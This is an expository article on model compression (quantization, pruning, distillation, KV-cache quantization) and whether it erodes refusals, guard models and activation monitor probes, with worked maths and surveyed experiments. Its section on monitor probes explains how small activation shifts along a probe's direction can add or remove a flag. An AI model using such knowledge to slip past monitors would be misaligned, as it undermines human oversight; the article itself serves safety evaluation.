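# Model compression and the loss of safety-relevant distinctions

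## Compression and the distinctions that safety depends on

Model compression is any change that makes a trained AI model smaller or cheaper to run. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and even a small chat model has billions of them. Developers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. Quantization, the most common form of compression, stores each weight in fewer bits, often four, so that the model fits on a laptop or needs fewer processors in a data centre. Other forms remove weights, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or reduce the working memory a model uses as it processes text.

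Compression usually lowers average test scores only slightly, but an average doesn't show which abilities got worse. Safety depends on some fairly narrow distinctions. For example, a chat model should refuse to help someone poison a relative but should tell a worried parent which cleaning products are poisonous. A compressed copy could become worse at telling such requests apart and still do well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

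Suppose a developer runs safety tests on a 16-bit chat model with 8 billion weights and publishes the results along with the weights. A volunteer then converts the model to 4 bits and uploads the copy, which most users download because it is much smaller. According to the documentation for the *quantize* tool in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, 4-bit conversion shrinks Llama 3.1 8B from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB. The published safety results now describe a model that few of these users run. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, treats this as the normal situation on phones and laptops. People usually check only the copy's capability and assume that it refuses the same requests as the original.

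Some 4-bit models avoid this problem, which arises when someone compresses a model after its developer has tested it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company ran the last stage of training with over 90 per cent of the weights in a 4-bit format, so the released model was 4-bit from the start.

### Rounding four weights

This example uses four weights: 0.12, −0.53, 0.31 and 0.70. Four bits allow sixteen codes, here the whole numbers from −8 to 7. Multiplying a code by a fixed step turns it back into a weight. With a step of 0.1, the largest weight, 0.70, corresponds exactly to the highest code, 7.

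| Original weight | Code | Stored value | Rounding error (stored minus original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| −0.53 | −5 | −0.5 | +0.03 |
| 0.31 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |

How much these rounding errors matter depends on the input. A layer of the model multiplies each weight by an incoming number, called an activation, and adds the products. If all four activations equal 1, the original and rounded weights both give 0.60 because the errors cancel. If the second activation is 10 and the others stay at 1, the original weights give −4.17 and the rounded ones −3.90, a difference of 0.27. Much of the argument about compression and safety concerns which inputs produce different outputs after compression, and whether the differences are large enough to change what the model does.

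One large weight can make the rounding much coarser for the others. If the 0.70 were 7.0, the step would have to grow to 1.0, and the other three weights would round to 0, −1 and 0. Quantizers limit this effect by dividing the weights into groups, typically of 32 to 256, and giving each group its own step, or scale. Some formats add an offset as well. These values have to be stored, so a "4-bit" model needs more than 4 bits per weight. In the default format that Kaya tested, each group of 64 weights carries 32 bits of scale and offset, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the total is 5. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the average squared error, which is the step squared divided by twelve. One more bit roughly halves the step, so it cuts that error to about a quarter.

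### The common methods

Round-to-nearest only rounds the weights, as the table shows, and needs no other data. More elaborate methods also run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which errors most disrupt its internal computations.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights column by column. After each column, it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel the error just made. The goal is to minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W holds the original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights, and X the layer's inputs on the calibration data. These data were 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from randomly crawled websites. An error on a harmful request therefore counts towards this goal only to the extent that ordinary web text produces similar inputs to the layer.

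AWQ builds on the worked example's observation that an error does more damage where it meets a large activation. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights that meet large activations by some factor and divides the activations by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged but makes the rounding error smaller relative to the weight. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) first established how few weights matter this much. In a 3-bit version of OPT-6.7B, an open language model, keeping 1 per cent of the weight channels at 16 bits undid nearly all the damage to text prediction, provided they chose the channels by the size of the activations. Choosing by the size of the weights undid less than a tenth of it.

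GGUF, llama.cpp's file format, supports several families of quantizer. The older ones give each block of 32 weights one scale. The "k-quants" divide blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups and round the scales too. A third family, the "i-quants", replaces each small group of weights, usually eight, with an index into a codebook of reference patterns, as *Llamas on the Web* (2026) explains. The widely used preset Q4_K_M is a medium-sized 4-bit k-quant that uses 4.89 bits per weight on Llama 3.1 8B. Volunteers developed these formats largely through code contributions and informal benchmarks, so the reasons for particular design choices can be hard to find.

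MXFP4, the format of OpenAI's model, has unevenly spaced codes: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6 (*Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic*, 2026). Each block of 32 weights shares a scale that must be a power of two. With a scale of one eighth, the four weights above become 0.125, −0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, and the error on 0.31 grows from −0.01 to −0.06. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses the same sixteen codes, but with blocks of 16 and finer scales. *Golden Ruler* (2026) points out that two files can contain identical codes and still decode to different weights.

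"4-bit" is thus an imprecise label. Two builds (compressed copies) of the same model can take up the same space but have quite different rounding errors, so a safety result for one may not hold for the other.

### Pruning, distillation and the key-value cache

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the model. At a sparsity of 50 per cent, the simplest rule would set the two weights smallest in magnitude, 0.12 and 0.31, to zero and leave −0.53 and 0.70 unchanged. Rounding makes a small error in almost every weight, whereas pruning makes large errors in some weights and none in others. Pruning can also remove entire layers, and llama.cpp's conversion tool has an option for this. Developers often retrain a pruned model to repair it, and retraining can itself change how the model behaves.

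Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student has its own weights, so there is no rounding error to measure. It also doesn't automatically inherit the teacher's refusals. If the training examples contain few harmful requests, the student gets little training in declining them, even if the teacher reliably refuses such requests.

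Quantizing the key-value cache does not change a model's weights. Each layer of a language model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token so far, and the model uses them whenever it produces a new token. In a long conversation, this cache can take up more memory than anything else. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) studies what happens when an operator stores the cache at low precision, often 4 or 2 bits. This introduces rounding error into every attention score, which determines how much each earlier token counts. Because the compression is a setting in the serving software, comparing the operator's weights with the developer's would not reveal it.

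### Perplexity as the acceptance check

People who compress models need a quick way to tell whether a build is any good, and for years that has been perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts a fixed piece of text. For a text of T tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big),$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of seven, and lower is better. Llama.cpp's documentation names perplexity as a usual measure of the loss, together with a statistic for how far the copy's predictions depart from the original's. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide, which the makers of the Qwen models wrote for their users, gives a one-line command for converting a model and then describes a single check, perplexity on Wikipedia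 text.

Perplexity reveals serious damage. When Frantar and colleagues rounded the 175-billion-weight OPT model to 3 bits with round-to-nearest, its perplexity rose from 8.34 to about 7,300, but with GPTQ it rose only to 8.68. The change is slight in the kind of build people use. Kurt found that quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Q4_K_M raised its perplexity from 7.32 to 7.56, which means it gave the right token about 3 per cent less probability on average. Its mean score over five benchmarks fell from 69.47 to 69.15, and its file was 69 per cent smaller.

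Perplexity is a weak safety check, though, because it averages over every token in the test text. If a text of 300,000 tokens had 100 places where a refusal should begin, and compression cut the model's probability of starting a refusal at each one from 0.9 to 0.3, perplexity would rise only from 7.32 to 7.323. The usual test text is even less suitable, since Wikipedia articles contain no requests to refuse. Xu and colleagues add that perplexity measures likelihood rather than behaviour, so a model can predict safe text very well and still comply with a request that the original refused. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 3 per cent, while 15.2 per cent of its refusals turned into compliance.

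Richer quality measures do not obviously fix this. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested the practice of approving a build because its answers still look good, and found nine builds that maintained or improved their quality while their refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Frantar and colleagues had already called in 2022 for a thorough study of how compression affects secondary measures, particularly bias.

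### Refusal, guard models and monitor probes

A safety-relevant distinction is a difference between inputs, or between a model's internal states, that a safety behaviour must respond to. Deployed systems store these distinctions in three kinds of place, and compression affects each one differently.

Developers train a chat model to refuse after it has learned to predict text, by rewarding replies that decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones. The resulting behavior is spread through the same weights that the model uses for arithmetic and translation, so compressing the model also compresses the weights that produce refusals. Refusal may nonetheless be quite concentrated in the model's activations and replies. Kaya draws on earlier findings that refusal is settled largely in the first few tokens of a reply, and that a single direction in the activations mediates it. (A direction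 is a weighted combination of the activations, and this one takes higher values on requests that the model refuses.) Good refusal also requires helping with harmless requests, which a test made only of harmful ones can't measure, because a model that declined every request would pass it.

A guard model is a separate model that reads a request or a reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Llama Guard and WildGuard are well-known examples. Because a guard has its own weights, an operator can compress the chat model and leave the guard at 16 bits, or do the reverse. The guard reads only text, so compressing the chat model can affect it only by changing the replies it labels.

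A monitor probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes the chat model's activations at some layer and flags a condition such as a harmful request or an intention to deceive. If h is the list of activations and w the probe's weights, the score is w·h plus a constant, and the probe raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The probe has only a few thousand numbers, so compressing it saves almost nothing. The risk comes from changes to the activations it takes as input, which keeping the probe at full precision does not prevent. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers train a probe once on the original model and freeze it, then quantize or otherwise alter the model. If compression changes the activations from h to h + e, the score changes by w·e. A small change along w may therefore be enough to add or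 remove a flag, even though a large change perpendicular to w would not affect the score.

### Three hypotheses

Evidence that a compressed model has become less safe is compatible with three rather different accounts of why.

The **general-loss hypothesis** holds that compression makes a model less safe by making it less capable overall. Recognising a harmful request can take skill, such as when the user has wrapped it in a story or a coding exercise, and a weaker model will recognise fewer of them. If this is right, the builds whose perplexity or benchmark accuracy worsens most should also lose the most refusals, and a build that loses no capability should be about as safe as the original. Ordinary acceptance checks with a strict threshold would then be enough. Kadadekar's nine builds are hard to reconcile with this view, unless the quality measures were too crude to register a real decline.

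According to the **fragile-input hypothesis**, compression mainly damages decisions that involve rare inputs or have small margins. The margin of a decision is how far the model's score for its chosen answer exceeds its score for the alternative. If compression moves scores by about 0.2, a refusal with a margin of 2.0 will survive, but one with a margin of 0.1 may not. The same applies to a diagnosis or translation with a small margin. Experiments on image classifiers made this idea prominent by showing that overall accuracy can hold steady while accuracy on a small set of pictures falls sharply. If the hypothesis is right, safety would suffer because disguised harmful requests are uncommon and decisions about them have small margins. The remedy would be to test compressed models on hard and unusual inputs of every kind.

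Rarity and narrow margins need not go together. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much worse four language models predicted each of 10,000 web documents after quantization to 3 or 4 bits. Predictions worsened most on largely the same documents whichever method was used, with an average correlation of 0.82 between methods, so fragility seems to depend partly on the input. But quantization harmed rare material, if anything, less than common material. This is evidence against the part of the hypothesis about rarity, at least for text prediction and factual recall, but not against the part about margins.

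The **selective-loss hypothesis** makthe stronger claim that compression damages safety distinctions more than other distinctions of similar rarity and difficulty. This might happen because, as Xu and colleagues argue, refusal depends on a few directions that carry much less than their share of the activations' total strength, so noise too weak to disturb the model as a whole can still overwhelm them. If something like this holds generally, testing on hard inputs will not be enough, and there is a case for protecting the safety-relevant parts of a model from compression.

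A drop in refusals is not enough to distinguish between these accounts. It could also come from a threshold shift, in which the compressed model refuses fewer requests of every kind but still separates harmful requests from harmless ones as well as the original did. To support selective loss, an experiment has to compare the harmful–harmless distinction with one unrelated to safety, such as whether a question concerns tax or accounting. The inputs for both distinctions have to be equally rare for the original model and classified by it with equal margins. The fragile-input hypothesis predicts similar losses on both distinctions, while selective loss predicts a larger loss on the harmful–harmless one.

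## Theories of which distinctions compression damages

Most theoretical work on compression is about how much a model's loss rises, or how many of its answers change, regardless of subject. It gives several reasons why compression should affect some inputs more than others. Those inputs may well include harmful requests, but that is a weaker claim than saying compression selectively damages safety-relevant distinctions, which would need a reason specific to safety.

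### Gradient and curvature

Take a group of inputs a, such as medical questions or disguised harmful requests, and let L_a(W) be the model's average loss on that group when its weights are W. (Loss is the quantity that training reduces. For a language model it is the logarithm of perplexity.) Compression changes the weights by some amount Δ. If Δ is small, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L_a(W+\Delta)-L_a(W)\;\approx\; g_a^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}H_a\,\Delta .$$

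The gradient g_a lists how fast the group's loss rises as each weight increases. The Hessian H_a is the matrix of second derivatives, and it measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes. For quantization, Δ is the rounding error, and for pruning, it is minus the original value for each removed weight and zero for the rest.

Tran, Fioretto and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Has a Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used this expansion to explain why pruning reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Group a's extra loss is at most about ‖g_a‖‖Δ‖ + ½λ_a‖Δ‖², where λ_a is the largest eigenvalue of H_a, the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Δ is the same for every group, so the loss can increase more for a group with a larger gradient or sharper curvature.

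Rare groups can easily have large gradients. Training stops near a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero, but the groups' own gradients may cancel there without being zero themselves. Suppose one group supplies 99 per cent of the training data and another 1 per cent, and their loss gradients are g₁ and g₂. Then 0.99g₁ + 0.01g₂ = 0, so g₂ = −99g₁. To first order, a weight change that lowers the common group's loss by 0.001 raises the rare group's by 0.099 and leaves the average unchanged. But if the model fits both groups very well, both gradients are close to zero.

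Curvature depends on the model's confidence. For a yes-or-no decision that a single layer makes from activations x, the Hessian is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the probability of "yes". The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the uncertain decision has about 25 times the curvature for the same activations. Larger activations also increase curvature. Chang and colleagues found that the size of a model's internal activations indicates which inputs quantization will hurt. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, the gradient term also averages zero. A rounding step of s gives an error variance of s²/12, so the expected rise in loss is then s²/24 times the sum of the Hessian's diagonal.

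These formulas are better for ranking groups than for predicting the size of the damage. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral* that gradient and Hessian estimates understate quantization's effect on the loss by orders of magnitude, mainly because the expansion is accurate only very close to the original weights. Qin, Li and colleagues argue in *First-Order Error Matters* that methods which correct for rounding error should keep the gradient term, which is commonly dropped as a shortcut. At 2 bits, the assumption that quantization changes the weights only slightly may not hold at all. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish a gradual loss of signal from a breakdown of the computation itself in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*.

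The expansion has no term for harm. Refusals are at risk if refusal training left them with a large gradient or left the model unsure whether to refuse. Tax questions with the same gradient and curvature are at equal risk. A rounding error could happen to line up with the gradient for harmful requests, but the expansion gives no reason to expect it.

### What the calibration text protects

GPTQ and its relatives do give a reason why errors might line up badly for some inputs. For one row of a layer's weights with rounding error δ, the quantity that GPTQ minimises is proportional to

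$$\delta^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]\,\delta ,$$

where the average runs over the activations x that the calibration text produces. An error in a given direction therefore counts in proportion to how strongly that text activates the direction. If the mean squared activation along one direction is a ten-thousandth of that along another, an error 100 times as large costs the same. When GPTQ compensates for a rounding error, it will reduce error in the busy direction at the expense of the quiet one. (It also adds a small constant to every direction to keep the arithmetic stable, which limits the neglect.)

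Layer-by-layer methods also treat all of a layer's outputs as equally important. *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (Tseng, Sun and De Sa) approximates the curvature of the whole model's loss as the product of an input factor and an output factor. In these terms, layer-by-layer methods use E[xxᵀ] for the input factor and the identity matrix for the output factor. They therefore give an error that weakens the internal signal for refusal no more weight than an equal error in an output that later layers barely use.

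If the sample contains no harmful requests, the argument implies extra damage to refusal, but only through directions that harmful requests activate and the sample does not. A request for a poison recipe shares its grammar and much of its vocabulary with cookery pages, and the sample may also include ordinary news and fiction about crime. Refusal is exposed mainly if it relies on a feature that web pages seldom activate because nobody there is asking an assistant for anything. The model's knowledge of Swedish inheritance law or chess notation is exposed in the same way if the sample lacks those subjects. A similar problem affects methods that fix the range of a layer's activations in advance. Santini (2025), in *Probabilistic dynamic quantization for memory constrained devices*, points out that these methods assume a subset of the training data will reveal that range, although models are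 now pre-trained, further trained and used on different distributions.

The calibration argument supports the claim that compression does extra damage to distinctions absent from the calibration sample. Two predictions of this claim are easy to check. Round-to-nearest uses no sample, so it should not cause the extra damage. Adding harmful requests to the sample should reduce the damage, which is the idea behind safety-aware calibration.

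Evidence from reward models, which score replies so that developers can train or select on the scores, is mixed. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, calibrated GPTQ on chat and school mathematics, then tested whether persuasive wrong solutions to mathematics problems could fool the reward models. These solutions fooled the smallest model on 5.87 per cent of problems at full precision, 10.48 per cent after round-to-nearest and 6.98 per cent after GPTQ, so calibration helped on material that resembled the calibration sample. On a general benchmark, GPTQ changed fewer decisions than round-to-nearest in five of the six models. A smaller reconstruction error evidently does not guarantee fewer changed decisions, because in the sixth model GPTQ changed more (9.18 against 7.04 per cent) even though it reproduced the original computations about three times as accurately.

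### Margins and random error

If compression changes each score by at most ε, the top answer is certain to stay on top when it leads the runner-up by at least 2ε, because the leader can fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026), in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, restate this old result and note that an error shared by all the scores cancels out, however large.

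That guarantee assumes the worst. To get a probability, treat the change in the margin as random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the noise has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a decision with margin m flips with probability

$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi(-m/\sigma),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1, a margin of 4 flips about 0.003 per cent of the time, a margin of 2 about 2.3 per cent, and a margin of 0.5 about 31 per cent. Imagine 10,000 requests, of which 9,900 have a margin of 4 and 100 have a margin of 0.5. On average the first set produces 0.3 flips and the second 31. The overall change is three decisions in a thousand, and nearly all of it falls on 1 per cent of the requests.

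Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this account for language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, after finding that answers to multiple-choice questions changed mostly where the two best options had similar probabilities. Later measurements match the extremes of the curve fairly well. Xiao and Cao (2026), in *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?*, studied a search system that compares compressed vectors. They found that 48.6 per cent of comparisons flipped when the margin was below a quarter of the typical error, while none of the 309 comparisons with a margin above five times the error flipped. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) fitted the Gaussian curve to two language models that fill in text in parallel. The curve came within 0.1 percentage points of the observed flip rate on one model and 0.8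 on the other.

Unfamiliar questions often have small margins, but the margin seems to matter more than the unfamiliarity. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a 421-million-weight model that chooses among listed options. Only 4 per cent of the questions that resembled its training data had a margin below 1, against 59 per cent of questions from public benchmarks. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3 per cent of decisions on the familiar questions and 21.4 per cent on the benchmark questions. A set of personnel questions had option names that were absent from training, yet the model answered them with nearly its usual margins. Decisions on those questions flipped at least as often as decisions on the familiar ones under only 17 of the 35 compression methods tested.

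Margin noise can also make a model look less safe without pushing it towards compliance. Suppose the original model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and compression gives every decision a 4 per cent chance of flipping. On average, the compressed model loses 38 refusals and gains 2, so its refusal rate falls from 95 to 91.4 per cent. Shewale's group saw this effect in reward models. Wrong decisions near the boundary were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to flip as right ones, but right decisions were so much more common that the flips still usually reduced accuracy.

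### Where the noise model underpredicts

Shewale and colleagues estimated σ for reward models on half of a benchmark and used the simple formula to predict the flip rate on the other half. The prediction was too high in all 30 combinations of model and quantizer. For one small model, it was 11.8 per cent, against an observed 7.5 per cent. They then tested ordinary chat models as judges, which pick the better of two replies by answering "A" or "B". Here the formula's prediction was too low in two of six settings. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6 per cent of decisions would flip, but 37.6 per cent did. Some of those flips had margins of three to five σ, which Gaussian noise almost never reverses. A chat model also refuses requests through its choice of words, so these underestimates seem more relevant to safety than the overestimates for reward models.

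Other models show a similar but thinner tail. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested a model that chooses among fixed options. They found that 86 per cent of the flips in its NVFP4 build came from the 16 per cent of questions on which the original was less than 70 per cent sure. The build also flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90 per cent sure. That rate is tiny for a customer-service classifier, but it might matter for a filter that handles millions of requests a day.

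*Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama, 2026) models a systematic change in the margin as well as noise. After quantization, a margin m becomes roughly cm + b, with c usually below 1, so margins shrink. Shrinkage alone does not reverse a decision, because cm has the same sign as m, but it leaves less room for noise. Halving a margin of 4 raises its chance of flipping from 0.003 per cent to 2.3 per cent. *Sirius-Tiamat* reports that Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama's fitted line predicted flip rates for 16 language models.

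*Sirius-Tiamat* repeated the test on its own model and got a different pattern. Compression lowered the margins by an amount that grew from 0.02 at 8 bits to 1.23 at 3 bits, but it barely scaled them, with c between 0.95 and 1.01. Unbiased noise would cause part of this drop, because the margin compares the original answer with its best rival, and at least one of several rivals will usually gain on the original. The line predicted the share of answers that flipped to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width, but its predictions were too low at 6 bits and below. At 4 bits, it predicted that 4.2 per cent would flip, and 5.4 per cent did. The line failed when whole layers were removed. With the top eight layers gone, it predicted that 11.6 per cent would flip, and only 2.4 per cent did.

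*A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips under Post-Training Quantization* (Razan and Shivam, 2026) reports the test most directly related to safety. Kaya describes it as a comparison between real 4-bit error and isotropic noise, which is random changes to the weights with no preferred direction. Razan and Shivam measured the margins of the first token of a reply, where a refusal usually begins. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model were the ones that flipped, as the margin argument predicts. But the noise model predicted too few flips, so isotropic noise does not fully account for the effect of real rounding error on those refusals.

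An underprediction for refusals suggests selective loss only if it exceeds the underprediction for other first-token choices with the same margins. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models and found that, at small margins, compression lowered the margin about as often as it raised it. For a given overall change in the model's predictions, quantization and most other methods disturbed margins about as much as isotropic noise. Refusals would look unusual beside these results for ordinary text, but the comparison is loose because Felicio matched the noise to compression by the change in the output. A quantizer could pass that test while changing the output much more than weight noise of the same size. Controls with carefully matched noise address part of this problem.

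### How training affects the loss

How much a model loses also depends on its size and how much text it was trained on. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reports on more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different stages of training and then quantized. Small models trained on a lot of text lost far more under low-bit quantization than large models or models trained on little text. The paper's extrapolation from these results suggests that low-bit versions of future models trained on over 100 trillion tokens might perform poorly.

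Later work disputes the cause. In most training runs the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, falls towards the end, so a checkpoint trained on more text may also be further into this decline. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantization error rose sharply once the decline began. The researchers then trained models on between 12 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the rate at a different point in each run, and all had nearly the same quantization error at the end. Models trained with a higher peak learning rate also lost less when quantized. If this holds at larger scales, the apparent effect of more training text comes partly from settings that developers can change.

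Both findings concern average loss, so they are relevant to the general-loss hypothesis. They imply that a safety result for one model's 4-bit version may not apply to a model of the same size with a different training schedule, but they don't explain why compression would damage refusals more than arithmetic.

Rounding makes a small change spread across many weights noisier but leaves most of it in place. This weakens the theory that refusal is especially vulnerable because developers add it late, with small weight changes that rounding could wipe out. Suppose refusal training raises 10,000 weights by 0.01 each, and the quantizer's step is 0.1. A weight will usually round to the same code as before, but about one in ten lies close enough to a boundary to move, and it moves by a whole step. If the weights' positions between codes are effectively random, the total rise is 100 before rounding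 and about 100 after it, with a typical error of 3. Rounding is a more serious risk to a change that depends on a handful of weights.

Training also determines which decisions have wide margins. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues used the same image models to classify pictures and to find similar ones. Four-bit rounding changed 6.2 per cent of one model's classifications and 45.5 per cent of its top search results. They attribute the difference to training. A classifier learns to separate the right class from every other class, but a search model learns only to separate a match from a sample of non-matches, so its training doesn't push the best result away from the second best. Refusal training likewise covers only a sample of harmful requests. A plain request for a bomb recipe probably has a wide margin because developers include many like it in training, but a harmful request disguised in an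 unfamiliar way may have almost none. This theory predicts losses where refusal training was thin, and it would also predict losses in tax law if training there was thin.

### Separating weak refusals from a weakness of refusal

In the margin model, a decision with original margin m flips with probability Φ(−(cm + b)/σ), where c is the shrinkage factor, b the offset and σ the noise level. If the fragile-input hypothesis is right, these three parameters are the same for refusals as for other decisions, and compression damages refusals only when m is small. Selective loss requires at least one of them to be worse for the harmful–harmless distinction. Xu and colleagues' argument about weak refusal directions in effect implies a larger σ relative to m.

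| Effect of compression on a decision | Flips at margin 2 | Flips at margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise (c = 1, b = 0, σ = 1) | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| Twice the noise (σ = 2) | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Margins halved (c = 0.5) | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Margins lowered by 1 (b = −1) | 15.9% | 0.13% |

Selective loss would therefore make refusals flip more often than other decisions with the same margin, and ideally the comparison would cover several margins. For 1,000 decisions of each kind with a margin of 2, the first two rows of the table imply about 23 and 159 flips respectively, a difference large enough to detect easily. The count must also include harmless requests to rule out a threshold shift.

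A distinction with ordinary margins could still be damaged because the calibration text has no examples of it, so rarity needs a separate control. An experimenter could quantize the same model twice, leaving harmful requests out of one calibration sample and tax questions out of the other. If only absence from the sample matters, each distinction should lose about as much in the build whose sample omits it. A larger loss for the harmful–harmless distinction would be some evidence of selective loss. If that larger loss also appeared under round-to-nearest, which uses no calibration text, the calibration text could not be the cause.

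## Experiments on rare and difficult inputs

The fragile-input hypothesis draws heavily on experiments with image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) asked whether a small loss of accuracy from compression is spread evenly or concentrated in a few classes and images. The figures here are from their later revision of the paper.

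The experiments used ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, which the networks labelled as blond or not). Two networks trained on the same data disagree about some pictures even without compression, so the experiments compared groups of 30 networks, one group for each setting. Pruning set the smallest weights to zero during training, until 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent were zero. Quantization reduced the weights from 32 bits to 16 or 8 after training.

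For a class c, let β₀ᶜ be the uncompressed networks' accuracy on that class and β₀ their overall accuracy, and let βₜᶜ and βₜ be the same quantities after compression. The null hypothesis is that the class keeps its position relative to the whole:

$$\frac{\beta_0^{c}}{\beta_0}=\frac{\beta_t^{c}}{\beta_t}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, compression reduces accuracy on every class by the same proportion. If overall accuracy falls from 76.68 to 72.60 per cent, a class that started at 40 per cent should fall to 37.9. The significance test doesn't quite match this hypothesis, because it uses differences instead of ratios. It subtracts each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on the class, then checks whether these gaps differ between the compressed and uncompressed groups. The class in this example fits the null hypothesis exactly, but its gap narrows by about 2 points, which might be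 enough for the test to flag it. The mismatch is negligible where overall accuracy hardly changes, but it could inflate the number of flagged classes at 90 per cent sparsity.

An individual picture is a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common label among the 30 pruned networks differs from the most common label among the 30 unpruned ones. The definition doesn't use the true label, so it includes pictures that the pruned networks get right and the unpruned ones get wrong.

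| ImageNet networks | Accuracy | Classes flagged (of 1,000) | Exemplars (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – | – |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

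Some of the flagged classes did better than the average class, but the losses were larger than the gains, so the damage was more concentrated than the benefit.

### How much of this is chance

With a significance threshold of 0.05, the test would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes even if compression had no effect. Rounding to 16 bits barely changes the model, since a typical weight changes by at most one part in 2,000, and the test flagged 58 classes. It flagged only slightly more after 30 per cent of the weights were pruned. The 8-bit counts are well above chance, although up to 50 of the 119 classes flagged for the fixed-point version may be false alarms. At 90 per cent sparsity, the test flagged 637 classes, few of them by chance.

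The exemplar counts are weaker evidence. Rounding to 16 bits should leave almost every label unchanged, yet it produced 2,019 exemplars. The likely reason is that the researchers trained each group of networks independently, so the 16-bit networks were a new set of 30. If so, repeating the training is enough to change the most common label of about 2,000 pictures. The counts for 30 per cent pruning, 50 per cent pruning and both kinds of 8-bit quantization are all within 200 of this figure, so they are not evidence that compression affected individual pictures. Pruning does seem to have an effect at 70 per cent sparsity, which added about 1,000 exemplars, and at 90 per cent, which added about 3,100.

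Hooker and colleagues concluded that quantization causes less uneven harm than pruning. This holds for the settings they compared, but those settings compress the network by different amounts: 8-bit storage keeps a quarter of the original bits, while 90 per cent pruning keeps a tenth of the weights. Fixed-point quantization and 30 per cent pruning reached the same accuracy, 76.46 per cent, but quantization had more flagged classes (119 against 68). On CIFAR-10, pruning never led to more than two of the ten classes being flagged, perhaps because the network had spare capacity for an easy task.

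### What the affected pictures are like

The exemplars were hard for the uncompressed networks too. On ImageNet, these networks classified 76.75 per cent of all test pictures correctly, but only 39.81 per cent of the exemplars found at 90 per cent sparsity. They were correct on only 26.21 per cent of the exemplars found at 30 per cent sparsity, most of which probably reflect retraining.

To find out why, the researchers had 85 volunteers describe 1,230 pictures without knowing which were exemplars. The largest difference was that 43.55 per cent of exemplars required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9 per cent of other pictures. Exemplars also more often showed several objects (59.15 against 39.53 per cent) and more often had a wrong or inadequate label (20.05 against 8.90 per cent). Blurred or otherwise corrupted pictures were no more common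 among exemplars.

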